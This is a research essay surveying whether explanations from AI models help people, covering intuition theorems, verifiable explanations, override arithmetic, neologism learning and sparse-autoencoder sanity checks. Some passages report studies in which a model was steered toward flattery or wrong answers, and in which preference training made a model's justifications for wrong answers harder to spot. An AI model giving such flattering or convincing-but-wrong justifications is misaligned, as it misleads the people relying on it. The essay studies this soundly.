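| Y → Z ← Ŷ | Whether the model errs depends on both the true answer and the model's answer |
| H → Yᴴ, Ŷᴴ, Zᴴ | Intuition shapes the person's guesses about the true answer, the model's answer and the error |

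For someone diagnosing prostate cancer, H might include knowing where the prostate is and that dark areas suggest a tumour. H excludes general abilities, such as telling colours apart.

An explanation is linked to the true answer only through the model and the input. Suppose that in one world dark patches on a scan are tumours, and in another they are harmless shadows. The same model, run on the same scan, would give the same answer and the same explanation in both worlds, because it computes them without access to the truth. Nobody could use that explanation to find out which world they were in unless they already knew something relevant, such as that tumours look dark.

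Chen and colleagues allow that training a model on true answers makes its inner workings reflect the truth to some extent. But they assume that the model's answer is already the best it can give. On this assumption, whatever the model has learned about a scan is already reflected in the answer the person has seen.

They state two theorems. The first covers cases in which the person cannot see the model's answer. An explanation can then improve the person's guess at that answer, because the explanation and the answer come from the same model. An experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) illustrates this with an AI that sorted items into "Class A" and "Class B", labels that mean nothing outside the experiment. After training, 14 participants could state the AI's rule when all the explanations had been correct, 17 when 85% had been, 4 when 70% had been, and 2 when 55% had been.

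The second theorem applies when the person does see the model's answer. An explanation based only on the model then cannot improve the person's knowledge of the true answer, or of the model's errors, beyond what the answer conveyed. Complementary performance is therefore impossible in discovery tasks unless the person has some relevant intuition. A person without such intuition does best by always following the model.

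Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether the association is a good one. A software developer can judge the association because they know what basketball is, which is why explanations help with debugging. Other kinds of explanation have the same limitation. Counterfactual explanations identify a change to the input that would flip the model's answer, which shows where the model's decision boundary lies, but *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that they may not pinpoint where the model errs.

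Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reach a related result through decision theory. They consider an ideal reasoner who knows how inputs, predictions and true answers go together, and they write R for the best average score such a reasoner can achieve with given information. If a program computes the explanation from the input and the prediction, then

R(input, prediction, explanation) = R(input, prediction)

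People, unlike an ideal reasoner, could not have worked out the explanation themselves, so it may help them by saving them work. For example, someone deciding whether 8,051 is prime benefits from seeing that it equals 83 × 97, because multiplying is much easier than finding factors. A mathematician with unlimited time would not need the hint, and a child who had never learned to multiply could not use it.

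Guo and colleagues also discuss the child's position. A person with no information about how inputs or predictions relate to the truth has no basis for judging either the prediction or the explanation. An explanation would help such a person only if it contained facts about the truth, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Even a reliable probability would not raise the person's accuracy on a two-way decision, because the model's answer is still more likely to be right whenever that probability is above one half. But the person could use it to decide which cases to send for a second opinion.

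### How intuition can help or mislead

According to Chen and colleagues, a person with some intuition can use it to judge an explanation's relevance (whether the model used information that ought to matter) and mechanism (whether it used that information sensibly). A judge might reject a prediction of reoffending because it relies on race, a failure of relevance, or because it treats more education as a sign of higher risk, a failure of mechanism. In both cases, the explanation shows what the model did, and the judge uses prior knowledge to recognize the problem.

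Intuitions can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a model for detecting fake hotel reviews whose explanation highlighted the word "Chicago". The word was a useful clue in this dataset because the paid writers who produced the fake reviews were all writing about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention specific details such as a street or neighbourhood. A reader who relied on intuition would probably have dismissed the word as irrelevant and distrusted the model for the wrong reason.

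This is a serious problem for concepts that are new to experts. Experts who judge a concept by its relevance will tend to reject one that doesn't fit into what they already know, even though they could learn the most from such concepts. For example, a grandmaster who calls a pawn move "not natural" is applying a relevance test that AlphaZero's concept would fail.

The definition of intuition is also so broad that the theorem describes an extreme case, because almost nobody is in the alien's position. A layperson looking at an x-ray knows that bones are hard and that joints should move freely, and a chemist working on untested compounds knows a lot of chemistry. The theorem does not specify how much knowledge is enough.

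### Experiments that removed or contradicted intuition

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people recruited online. Each participant saw eight profiles and decided whether the person in each one earned more than $50,000 a year. Every profile came with a prediction and an explanation that named the more important of two features. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves, instead of using a real model, so that they could control whether these agreed with what people tend to believe.

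One group of 136 participants saw the features under their real names, education and age. The other 106 participants saw the same information as numbers labelled "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of their intuition about what the features meant. Chen and colleagues report that, as they expected, the second group agreed with the predictions more often, 70.64% of the time compared with 54.32% in the first group.

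That result is doubtful. The appendix breaks down the second group's agreement by profile, and the eight rates range from 39% to 49% and average 45%. The two sets of figures cannot both be right, and if the appendix is correct, the group without intuition followed the model less often than the first group did. The design also accounts for the first group's low rate, because half the predictions contradicted what education would suggest. A participant who ignored the model and went by education would have agreed with it exactly half the time.

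The second part of the experiment covered 70 participants in the first group who believed that income rises with education and age, and that education matters more. Every profile paired a master's degree with an age of 23 to 26, or a middle-school education with an age of 46 to 49, so one feature implied a higher income and the other a lower one. Each participant saw two profiles of each kind, so the counts in the table can be calculated from the percentages.

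| Model's prediction | Feature named in the explanation | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| What education suggests | Education | 127 of 140 (90.71%) |
| What education suggests | Age | 117 of 140 (83.57%) |
| The opposite | Age | 35 of 140 (25.00%) |
| The opposite | Education | 31 of 140 (22.14%) |

The large gap between the top two rows and the bottom two does not show that the explanations had any effect, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, people who ignored the explanations and relied on their own beliefs would have produced the same gap. The first two rows isolate the effect of the explanations, since the predictions were the same and only the explanations differed. When an explanation clashed with participants' beliefs, there were 10 fewer agreements with the model out of 140, a small but statistically significant effect (p = 0.017).

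The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether intuition helped anyone catch a mistake. Chen and colleagues write that their results "do not directly substantiate our primary theorems". The results support the weaker claim that people compare an explanation with what they already believe and trust the model slightly less when the two conflict.

### Explanations that let a person check the answer

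Many researchers have given people a model's advice together with explanations, but the person and model together have usually failed to outperform the better of the two alone. Fok and Weld argue that this happens because most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, while the person needs a way to check whether the answer is correct.

Their main example is a maze. The model says whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the model or solve the maze. If the model also draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking takes far less time than solving, and the person has to solve only the mazes where the model's path fails. The check can confirm only that a path exists, because a drawn path that crosses a wall does not rule out another path.

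Fok and Weld conjecture that a small change to the task would remove most of the benefit. Suppose the maze has three exits and the question is which one has the shortest route from the entrance. They predict that drawing the route to the model's chosen exit would not help much, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other two, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three would help. They did not test either prediction.

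The same format of explanation can therefore succeed on one task and fail on another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to verify where Albert Einstein was born. But if a model says a film review is favourable and highlights praise for the special effects, a person can't verify the answer from that alone, because the reviewer may have gone on to call the film terrible. The model would then have given a plausible reason for a wrong answer, which Fok and Weld think is common. Models also give poor reasons for correct answers. A person who notices the poor reason may wrongly reject the answer, and even if they don't, they still have to solve the problem from scratch.

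To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people check the model's answer, and the person and model together did not outperform both the person alone and the model alone. One of these tasks was predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. In 5, the explanation allowed checking, and the pair outperformed both. In the remaining 3, the pair also outperformed both, but so did people who saw only the model's answer and its confidence, so it is unclear whether the explanations contributed anything.

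The pattern fits the theory perfectly, but this may be partly because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, after the results were known. Independent raters who had not seen the results would have made the evidence stronger. The five successes also involved mazes and question-answering, where ordinary participants know what a correct answer looks like. Only two of the 29 entries, one with prototypes and one with similar images, used the kind of examples that concept explanations rely on.

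Checking an answer also requires knowledge. Fok and Weld acknowledge that the person must know enough about the task to recognise a solution, even if only that a path may not cross a wall. They compare this with psychologists' finding that a group working on a mathematical puzzle needs only one member with the right answer, as long as that member can demonstrate it and the others know enough to follow. An untrained user who sees five prototypes of an unfamiliar concept can perhaps check that a new scan resembles them, which confirms that the concept is present but not that it indicates disease.

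Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help even when it doesn't let people check the model's answer. A warning that the model is often unreliable doesn't show whether it is right in a particular case, but it might lead a doctor to rely more on what the patient said. In their reanalysis of a study on fake hotel reviews, highlighting random words increased accuracy by 7 percentage points and highlighting the words that mattered to the model increased it by 10, which also raises doubts about what the explanations in such experiments contribute. The objection weakens Fok and Weld's claim that checking is necessary. But it gives less reason to think that explanations help people without expert knowledge, because the doctor in the example has other information to use.

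In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) extended the idea of checking to language models, which often justify their answers in fluent prose. They measured how well a reader can tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the justification. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that are easy and hard to judge without the justification. A reader who accepts every answer therefore scores 0.5, even if the model is usually right.

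More accurate models did not score better on this measure. In one case, training a model on human preferences made its errors harder to spot. The raters, which were other language models, were shown justifications for wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that had fooled them when no justification was given. They caught 72% of these errors before the training and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 students on competition-level mathematics. The students correctly judged 127 of 152 answers without justifications and 123 of 152 with them. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the justifications helped. The two methods that did improve the score added information from outside the original justification. One compared the solution with alternative solutions, and the other drew on external fact-checking.

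### How good a person's overrides have to be

Simple arithmetic shows why advice so rarely leads to complementary performance. Suppose a model is right in 90% of two-way decisions, and a person sees each answer and may override it. Let a be the share of the model's errors that the person overrides, and b the share of its correct answers. With only two options, overriding an error always produces the right answer, so the person's accuracy is

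0.9(1 − b) + 0.1a

This is higher than 0.9 only if 0.1a is greater than 0.9b, so a must be more than nine times b. In 100 decisions, the model makes 10 errors. A person who catches 5 of them but also overrides 5 of the 90 correct answers is as accurate as the model, and a person who catches 5 but overrides 6 correct answers is less accurate.

Someone who overrides 20% of the answers at random has a = b = 0.2 and scores 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. A person with no relevant intuition is in this position, because they can make a exceed b only by luck. Every random override lowers expected accuracy, so such a person should never override, which gives 90%, the same as the model alone.

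The required ratio is p/(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, and it rises steeply as models improve.

| Model's accuracy | How many times larger than b the share a must be |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

An explanation can raise a by exposing errors, or lower b by reassuring the person about correct answers. If it only makes the model more persuasive, both shares fall. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reports this pattern in a reanalysis of a logical reasoning experiment, where explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. A persuasive explanation can bring a poor decision-maker closer to 90% accuracy, but it cannot take the pair above 90% unless the person's remaining overrides are right more often than wrong.

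An explanation that allows a reliable check makes b zero, so every error caught is a gain. Fok and Weld show that even a very weak model helps people who can check its answers, using the example of an AI that chooses among 1,000 labels and is right only 10% of the time. If its explanations let anyone tell when it is right, a person who scores 80% alone can accept those answers and work out the rest, for a total of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. A person who scores 50% alone would reach 55%.

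### Why the argument applies to advice more than teaching

The theorem about errors applies to a single decision by a person who can see the model's answer. Chen and colleagues assume in their main argument that the person's understanding does not change, and they include no step where the person finds out whether the model was right. In practice, people who make decisions for others usually get some feedback, and *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) notes that this feedback influences their later decisions.

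Feedback changes the value of learning the model boundary. Suppose that past outcomes have shown a model to be right 90% of the time, and that a novice who can only guess scores 50%. Explanations teach the novice to predict the model's answer correctly in 80% of new cases, and the novice's mistakes in doing so are unrelated to the model's own errors. Working without the model, the novice now scores

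0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

This is the same 74% that the person who overrode at random achieved, because both give the model's answer four times out of five. It is 16 points worse than following the model, but 24 points better than guessing, which is the alternative when the model is unavailable.

The alien would benefit in the same way. If it learned which words the model associates with each topic and knew that the model was usually right, it could sort new articles by itself. Chen and colleagues say the alien gains no understanding of what belongs in the sports category. But they measure understanding by how often a person's answers are correct, and by that measure the alien would improve.

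This is consistent with both theorems. The novice and the alien cannot see the model's answers when they are tested, so the first theorem applies, and it allows explanations to improve people's grasp of the model boundary. The track record then connects the model boundary to the truth. A defender of the sceptical view could count the track record as a form of task-specific intuition, but it is knowledge about the model, and a person can have it without any belief about how the inputs relate to the right answers.

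Chen and colleagues' framework allows for explanations that teach. It includes an arrow from the explanation to the person's later intuition. In their example, a reader works out why "Chicago" points to a fake review and so learns something about how people write fake reviews. Fok and Weld exclude the discovery of new knowledge from their claim, and suggest that people might learn to copy the patterns used by a model that outperforms them. The AlphaZero study tested something close to this, because the grandmasters solved the final puzzles without the program's help. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) also treats a lasting skill as the goal.

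In an appendix on learning over time, Chen and colleagues argue that a person without intuition still cannot learn more about the task than the model contains. Knowing the outcomes of decisions can remove this limit. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how accurate the model has been whenever an explanation highlights a particular feature, and the same could be done with concepts. Suppose that a certain concept is active in 10 of 100 decisions, and that the model is right in only 4 of those and in 86 of the other 90, for a total of 90. A person who reverses the model's answer whenever the concept is active, without knowing what the concept means, gets 6 + 86, or 92, right. Here a is 0.6 and b is about 0.044, so their ratio is 13.5, which is above nine.

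But a computer could apply the same rule, which leaves little for the person to contribute. With hundreds of discovered concepts, some would also appear to mark errors by chance, so anyone using this method would have to confirm the pattern on further outcomes.

Outcomes are hard to obtain in a domain without experts. If chemists tested 50 of a model's predictions and found that 45 were correct, they would have reason to learn how the model classifies compounds of that type. The track record would offer much less assurance about a compound unlike any they had tested, and an explanation drawn from the model alone could not show them whether the track record still applied.

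## The view that machine concepts need new words

Suppose a network sorts untested compounds by a pattern that no chemist has noticed. Chemists would have no word for the pattern, and if they borrowed a familiar one, such as "polarity", they might overlook how the pattern differs from polarity. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this problem affects all attempts to understand AI. They propose inventing new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts and teaching people what the words mean.

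### Why existing words may not be enough

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect close inspection to reveal differences even in concepts the two seem to share. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activation tracks fairly well whether a text is positive or negative. Researchers who call this "sentiment" may think it matches the human idea and stop looking for places where it doesn't. A label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind them that the overlap is only partial.

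A good word also has a useful level of detail. A full record of a network's calculations is too detailed to use in conversation, while a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to predict a move. The words that survive in a language fall between these extremes, because people rarely need a word for one exact arrangement of chairs and learn little from a word like "thing". Words also combine, so someone who knows "house" can make sense of "houseboat".

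Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough, but they argue that long descriptions are cumbersome. People who had to define a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to discuss architecture. This argument makes their claim weaker than their title suggests, because it implies that understanding AI with existing words is slow rather than impossible. They also accept that people can have a word for a concept without understanding it. A patient who hears that a scan shows "concept 37" learns nothing about the scan. The word becomes useful once people have learned the concept and want to discuss it.

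The argument for new words matters less for untrained users in domains that have experts, since the experts already have the words. A layperson looking at a knee x-ray needs to learn what a bone spur is, but the term already exists. New words would mainly help with concepts that are new to experts and in domains without experts.

### Teaching a language model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed a way to give a language model a new word and ask it what the word means. Language models convert each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add one word to the model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding. Everything else in the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. They tested the method on Gemma, a small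 language model from Google, in four steps:

1. They choose a concept, such as flattery, and have a stronger language model write answers that show it. The training set contains 2,100 examples based on 700 questions.
2. They add "Give me an X answer" to each question, where X is the new word. Its embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word. Training adjusts it until Gemma favours the flattering answers over its usual ones.
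3. They ask Gemma what the word means. Gemma either lists synonyms or answers 12 open-ended questions, and a stronger model condenses these replies into one long description.
4. They replace the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

Hewitt and colleagues call the third step self-verbalization and the fourth plug-in evaluation. Gemma never sees a description of the concept during training, so it was not obvious that it could provide one. Their score is the share of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers that a prompt closes:

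share of gap closed = (score with the prompt − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

A score above 100% means that Gemma showed the concept more strongly than the training answers did.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
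| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for every concept except long answers. The long descriptions were nearly as effective on average, but the one for "like" did poorly. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the stronger model noticed how often Gemma used "like" in its replies, but that the replies contained no explanation of the habit.

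Some of the synonyms seem to come from the word whose embedding the researchers copied. The embedding of the new word for short answers started as a copy of the one for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for the new word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The new word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". These synonyms may reflect the starting word more than anything the embedding gained in training.

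In an informal experiment with one-sentence answers, Gemma gave a more surprising synonym, "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65% of the gap between the original length and the training average. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models' behaviour but people find them odd or unrelated.

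A description can therefore pass the plug-in test even if a person learns nothing from it. The researchers could tell what "lack" did because they knew to count sentences, but a chemist given an equally odd synonym for an unfamiliar pattern in compounds would not know what to look for.

The seven concepts in the table are also all predefined, and people already have words for them. Another experiment used a concept closer to a machine's own: answers that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer. With a new word for this concept, 67% of Gemma's answers qualified, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. For short answers, examples worked better, at 92% compared with 74%. These figures measure how well Gemma learned the concept, not whether a person could say what the answers had in common.

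Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had earlier tried to use a new word to learn about Gemma. They had Gemma rate its own answers, then trained a word for "good" on its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to each question. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. It refused to give one that was "extremely not good", which fits its tendency to rate refusals low. In 50 samples of each kind, Gemma rated the "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 on average and the "not good" ones 3.2.

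The researchers worked out what Gemma's "good" meant by reading its answers, much as the grandmasters worked out AlphaZero's concepts by studying prototypes. The new word let them ask for more examples, including examples of the opposite, but they still had to find the pattern themselves. People who lack the knowledge to interpret prototypes would probably also struggle to find the pattern in these answers.

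### Teaching through dialogue

A teacher who noticed this trouble could try a different example or ask the learner what was unclear. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models teach their concepts this way. They define agentic interpretability as a process in which a model helps the user understand the model over several turns of conversation. The model keeps track of what the user knows and finds confusing, and it offers explanations without waiting for the right question.

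Their main example is a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then introduce a new concept called "super_chess_37", design puzzles for that player and answer the player's questions. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study did not have this kind of help.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest two ways to test whether a person has learned a machine concept. If the model can classify any input by whether the concept is present, the person can make the same judgement on new inputs, and the experimenter can compare the two. Otherwise, the experimenter can measure whether the person gets better at a practical task, for example whether a chess player's rating rises. The first test works in a domain without experts, but it shows only that the person has learned to predict the model, not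 that the concept leads to right answers.

Comparing such lessons would be difficult because every learner would have a different conversation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for learners during development, while keeping human learning as the final goal. The "lack" result is a reason for caution. Gemini responded to that word much as Gemma did, so a stand-in could pass a lesson that would make no sense to a human.

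The proposal also relies on a cooperative model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues recommend other methods for high-stakes safety work, where a model might try to deceive the user. Even a cooperative model may be a poor teacher. The researchers note that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers who form sentences fluently but can't explain the grammar.

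### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides some evidence about how much of a model's knowledge is available for such explanations. It studies Anthropic's Claude models with the Jacobian lens. For each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. The lens averages this effect over many texts, so the direction reflects a general tendency to use the word.

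They then split each of the model's concept vectors into two parts, a combination of up to 16 of these word directions and the remainder. The first part typically accounted for 6–7% of a concept vector's variance but had most of the influence on the model's output. In one test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. When the researchers replaced the first part with that of another item, the other item appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they made a change of the same size to the second part.

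The other 93% may include knowledge that the model can express. The lens covers only concepts that match a single vocabulary entry, so it misses any concept that takes a phrase to describe. It would also miss a concept for which no word exists.

The model also has some information that it normally puts into words only when asked. When Claude continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it breaks the lines in roughly the right place, so it must keep track of their length. In one such passage, Gurnee and colleagues found no number words in the lens's output, and changing the number directions did not move the line break. When they asked the model how long the line was, number words appeared in the lens's output and the model answered 46. The same change now turned the answer into 65.

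This result is encouraging for teaching through dialogue, because a question can bring out information the model was using but had not included in its output. But the researchers knew that line length mattered and had a word for it, whereas a user in a domain without experts may not know what to ask.

### Whether people could learn the concepts at all

New words and patient teaching would help only if people can learn the concepts. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives a reason to expect that they can. The hypothesis is that a short summary of a system is usually enough to predict its effects on distant things, and that many different kinds of minds will learn roughly the same summaries. For example, someone heating a room needs to know the air temperature but not the position of every molecule. If the hypothesis is true, people would already have many of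 a capable network's concepts. Wentworth hopes to test it with an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm to identify the abstractions in an environment.

Separately trained networks tend to develop similar representations, which fits the hypothesis. However, most of these networks learned from photographs, text and code that people produced, so the similarity may come from the data. AlphaZero developed many human chess concepts without seeing a human game, so human games can't explain that overlap. But chess has fixed rules that people and programs share, and the overlap is little evidence about the concepts that only AlphaZero has.

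The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has conjectured that machine concepts become harder for people to understand once models surpass human performance (Hubinger, 2019, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*). Olah thinks weak models use confused concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones. As models improve to roughly human performance, their concepts become clearer and closer to human ones. Beyond that point, he expects concepts that are still crisp but "quite alien". Hubinger adds that this decline in understanding may depend on the observer, and that a person with enough AI assistance might still understand the models.

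Olah's evidence for the first part is that a newer image classifier had clearer concepts than an older one, and the second part is a guess. In a review posted under Hubinger's article, Daniel Filan objects that researchers did not know how the classifiers constructed these concepts, so it was hard to say how human the concepts were. He adds that even a concept people could easily understand may be hard to find inside a network. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, like Olah, expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become superhuman.

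Lomasov and colleagues found that human concepts were harder to detect in the deeper layers of their chess network, which they describe as "alien". This seems relevant to Olah's conjecture, but the conjecture compares weaker models with stronger ones, while Lomasov and colleagues compared layers of a single model. They also looked only for six concepts that people had already named, so their results cannot show whether people could learn any others.

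Lomasov and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces so memorised openings are of little use. They trained their detectors on ordinary chess and applied them to 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled. Accuracy fell for all six concepts, by about 1.5 to 12 percentage points depending on the concept and method. For knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge), it fell from 84% to 72% with the best method. The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. This suggests that its version of a human concept may be narrower than the human one, which supports giving it a separate name. However, the result is weak evidence about superhuman concepts because the network plays much worse at Chess960.

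The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because a concept can be natural and still take years to learn. In a comment on Hubinger's article, Olah said he hoped people could, with effort, understand the concepts of AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program. He expected the most advanced concepts to be extremely useful to anyone who mastered them, but to require "more and more effort to understand".

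Only experiments with people could show how much effort is needed and whether new words or dialogue reduce it. None of the three papers that propose these methods reports a test with human learners in any domain. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which also uses language models to judge interpretability, leaves user studies to future work. Olah's comment includes one anecdote about learning a subject outside his field from a network. He wrote that studying image classifiers had taught him more than he ever needed to know about telling dog breeds apart. But Olah is an expert in reading networks, had studied these at length, and did not report testing himself on new photographs of dogs.

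## The view that a discovered concept should be tested by experiment

A dog breeder could have checked what Olah learned about dogs from image classifiers, but nobody can check a discovered concept this way in a domain without experts. One response is to treat the concept as a hypothesis about the world and test it like any other. On this view, whether a concept looks meaningful to people is little evidence for or against it.

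### Why looking meaningful is weak evidence

An explanation can look sensible and still depend heavily on the examples used to produce it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain a single network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The main concepts in the explanation of "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal.

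Labels for the network's individual units varied just as much. The researchers labelled 123 units with each collection, and the two labels were very different for 60 of them. One unit was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The researchers also used each collection to compute vectors for the same 32 concepts. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Each vector still generally detected its concept well within its own collection.

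The network never changed, so the differences must have come from the photographs. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's photographs and 0.5% of ADE20k's, which may be why "dog" helps to explain cornfields only with Pascal. All these methods use predefined concepts, but discovered concepts have a related weakness. People interpret a discovered concept by looking at its prototypes, and a different dataset would supply different prototypes, which might suggest a different meaning.

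Even a correct explanation can contain more concepts than people can use. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed photographs to 125 people recruited online and asked them which concepts on a list were present. With 8 concepts on the list, participants found 72% of those in the photograph and took a median of 17 seconds. With 32 concepts, they found 57% and took 46 seconds. The researchers then used these answers to work out which of four scenes the explanation indicated. The result matched the network's choice 63% to 65% of the time, barely better than the 60% achieved by people who saw only example photographs.

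Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit is approximate, because participants never had to recognise more than 32. It also rests partly on preference, since 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. But discovery algorithms often produce thousands of concepts, so somebody has to select a few. If researchers select the ones that look meaningful, they are relying on the judgement that supporters of this view distrust.

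### Interpretable features from random networks

A stricter check is to look for concepts in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their trained weights with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and the randomized models. Each entry in an autoencoder's list, called a feature, is a candidate for a discovered concept, since it might not affect the network's output.

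To score each feature, a second language model read passages that activated it and wrote an explanation. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in new passages were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranked a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The scores of the trained and randomised versions of the largest model overlapped. The only version that scored close to chance was a control that gave the network new random numbers for a word each time it occurred.

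The control suggests where the other features come from. A word normally enters a network as the same numbers every time, and random layers do not erase this regularity. Heap and colleagues give a simplified version of the argument. Suppose that an input x combines a few directions, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

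Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an autoencoder can still separate those entries. The autoencoder's features then describe only the text, not anything the network added.

Several people responded to the result in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* The title compares the result to a well-known study that used a dead salmon to cast doubt on brain scanning. One commenter argued that the scores were similar because both kinds of network have features that respond to a single word. These features are the easiest to explain, and all three random-network examples the commenter found in the paper's appendix were single-word features. The thread also quotes a 2023 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried the same thing on a small model. Anthropic's researchers found many single-word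 features in the random version but could not make much sense of the rest.

Heap and colleagues' measurements support this reply. In the trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, while features in the randomised models mostly responded to one word or a few. The researchers also cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They claim only that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has learned something from a trained network, and the replies do not refute that claim.

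A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some of the autoencoder's weights at random starting values, or allowed them to move only a limited distance. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of causal editing, which measures whether changing a feature makes a precise change to what the model does, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. In the least restricted version, the directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, so they were not purely random. But the similar scores on causal editing weaken the case that an intervention alone can show that a feature is genuine.

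Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as happens in practice, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most frequent. Autoencoders tend to miss rare patterns, which might matter most to a researcher looking for something nobody has noticed.

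Repeating the extraction offers some protection. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model, changing only the random starting values. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others. Features that almost always reappeared accounted for most of the accuracy in reconstructing the activations and predicting the next word. Features that almost never reappeared were more often about spelling or punctuation. A researcher could therefore begin with the stable features. But a stable feature may still reflect a quirk of the data rather than a fact about the subject, because a flaw in the data would probably turn up in every run.

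### What automatic names can add

Language models now write most feature names, because there are too many features for people to read through. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. The group also found that the explanations resemble the ones people write. This is reassuring for features of ordinary text, but it suggests that language models will struggle to explain the features that people struggle to explain.

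A language model can produce a term that the researcher doesn't know and combine familiar words into a new description. But its words come from human writing, so if nobody has found out what a pattern does, the model's description of it is only a guess.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, used the language model Claude to describe features of a network trained on proteins. They gave Claude example proteins with their entries in Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists record what they know about each protein. One feature matched no label in Swiss-Prot, but Claude's description identified it as a "hexapeptide beta helix", a structure biologists had already named.

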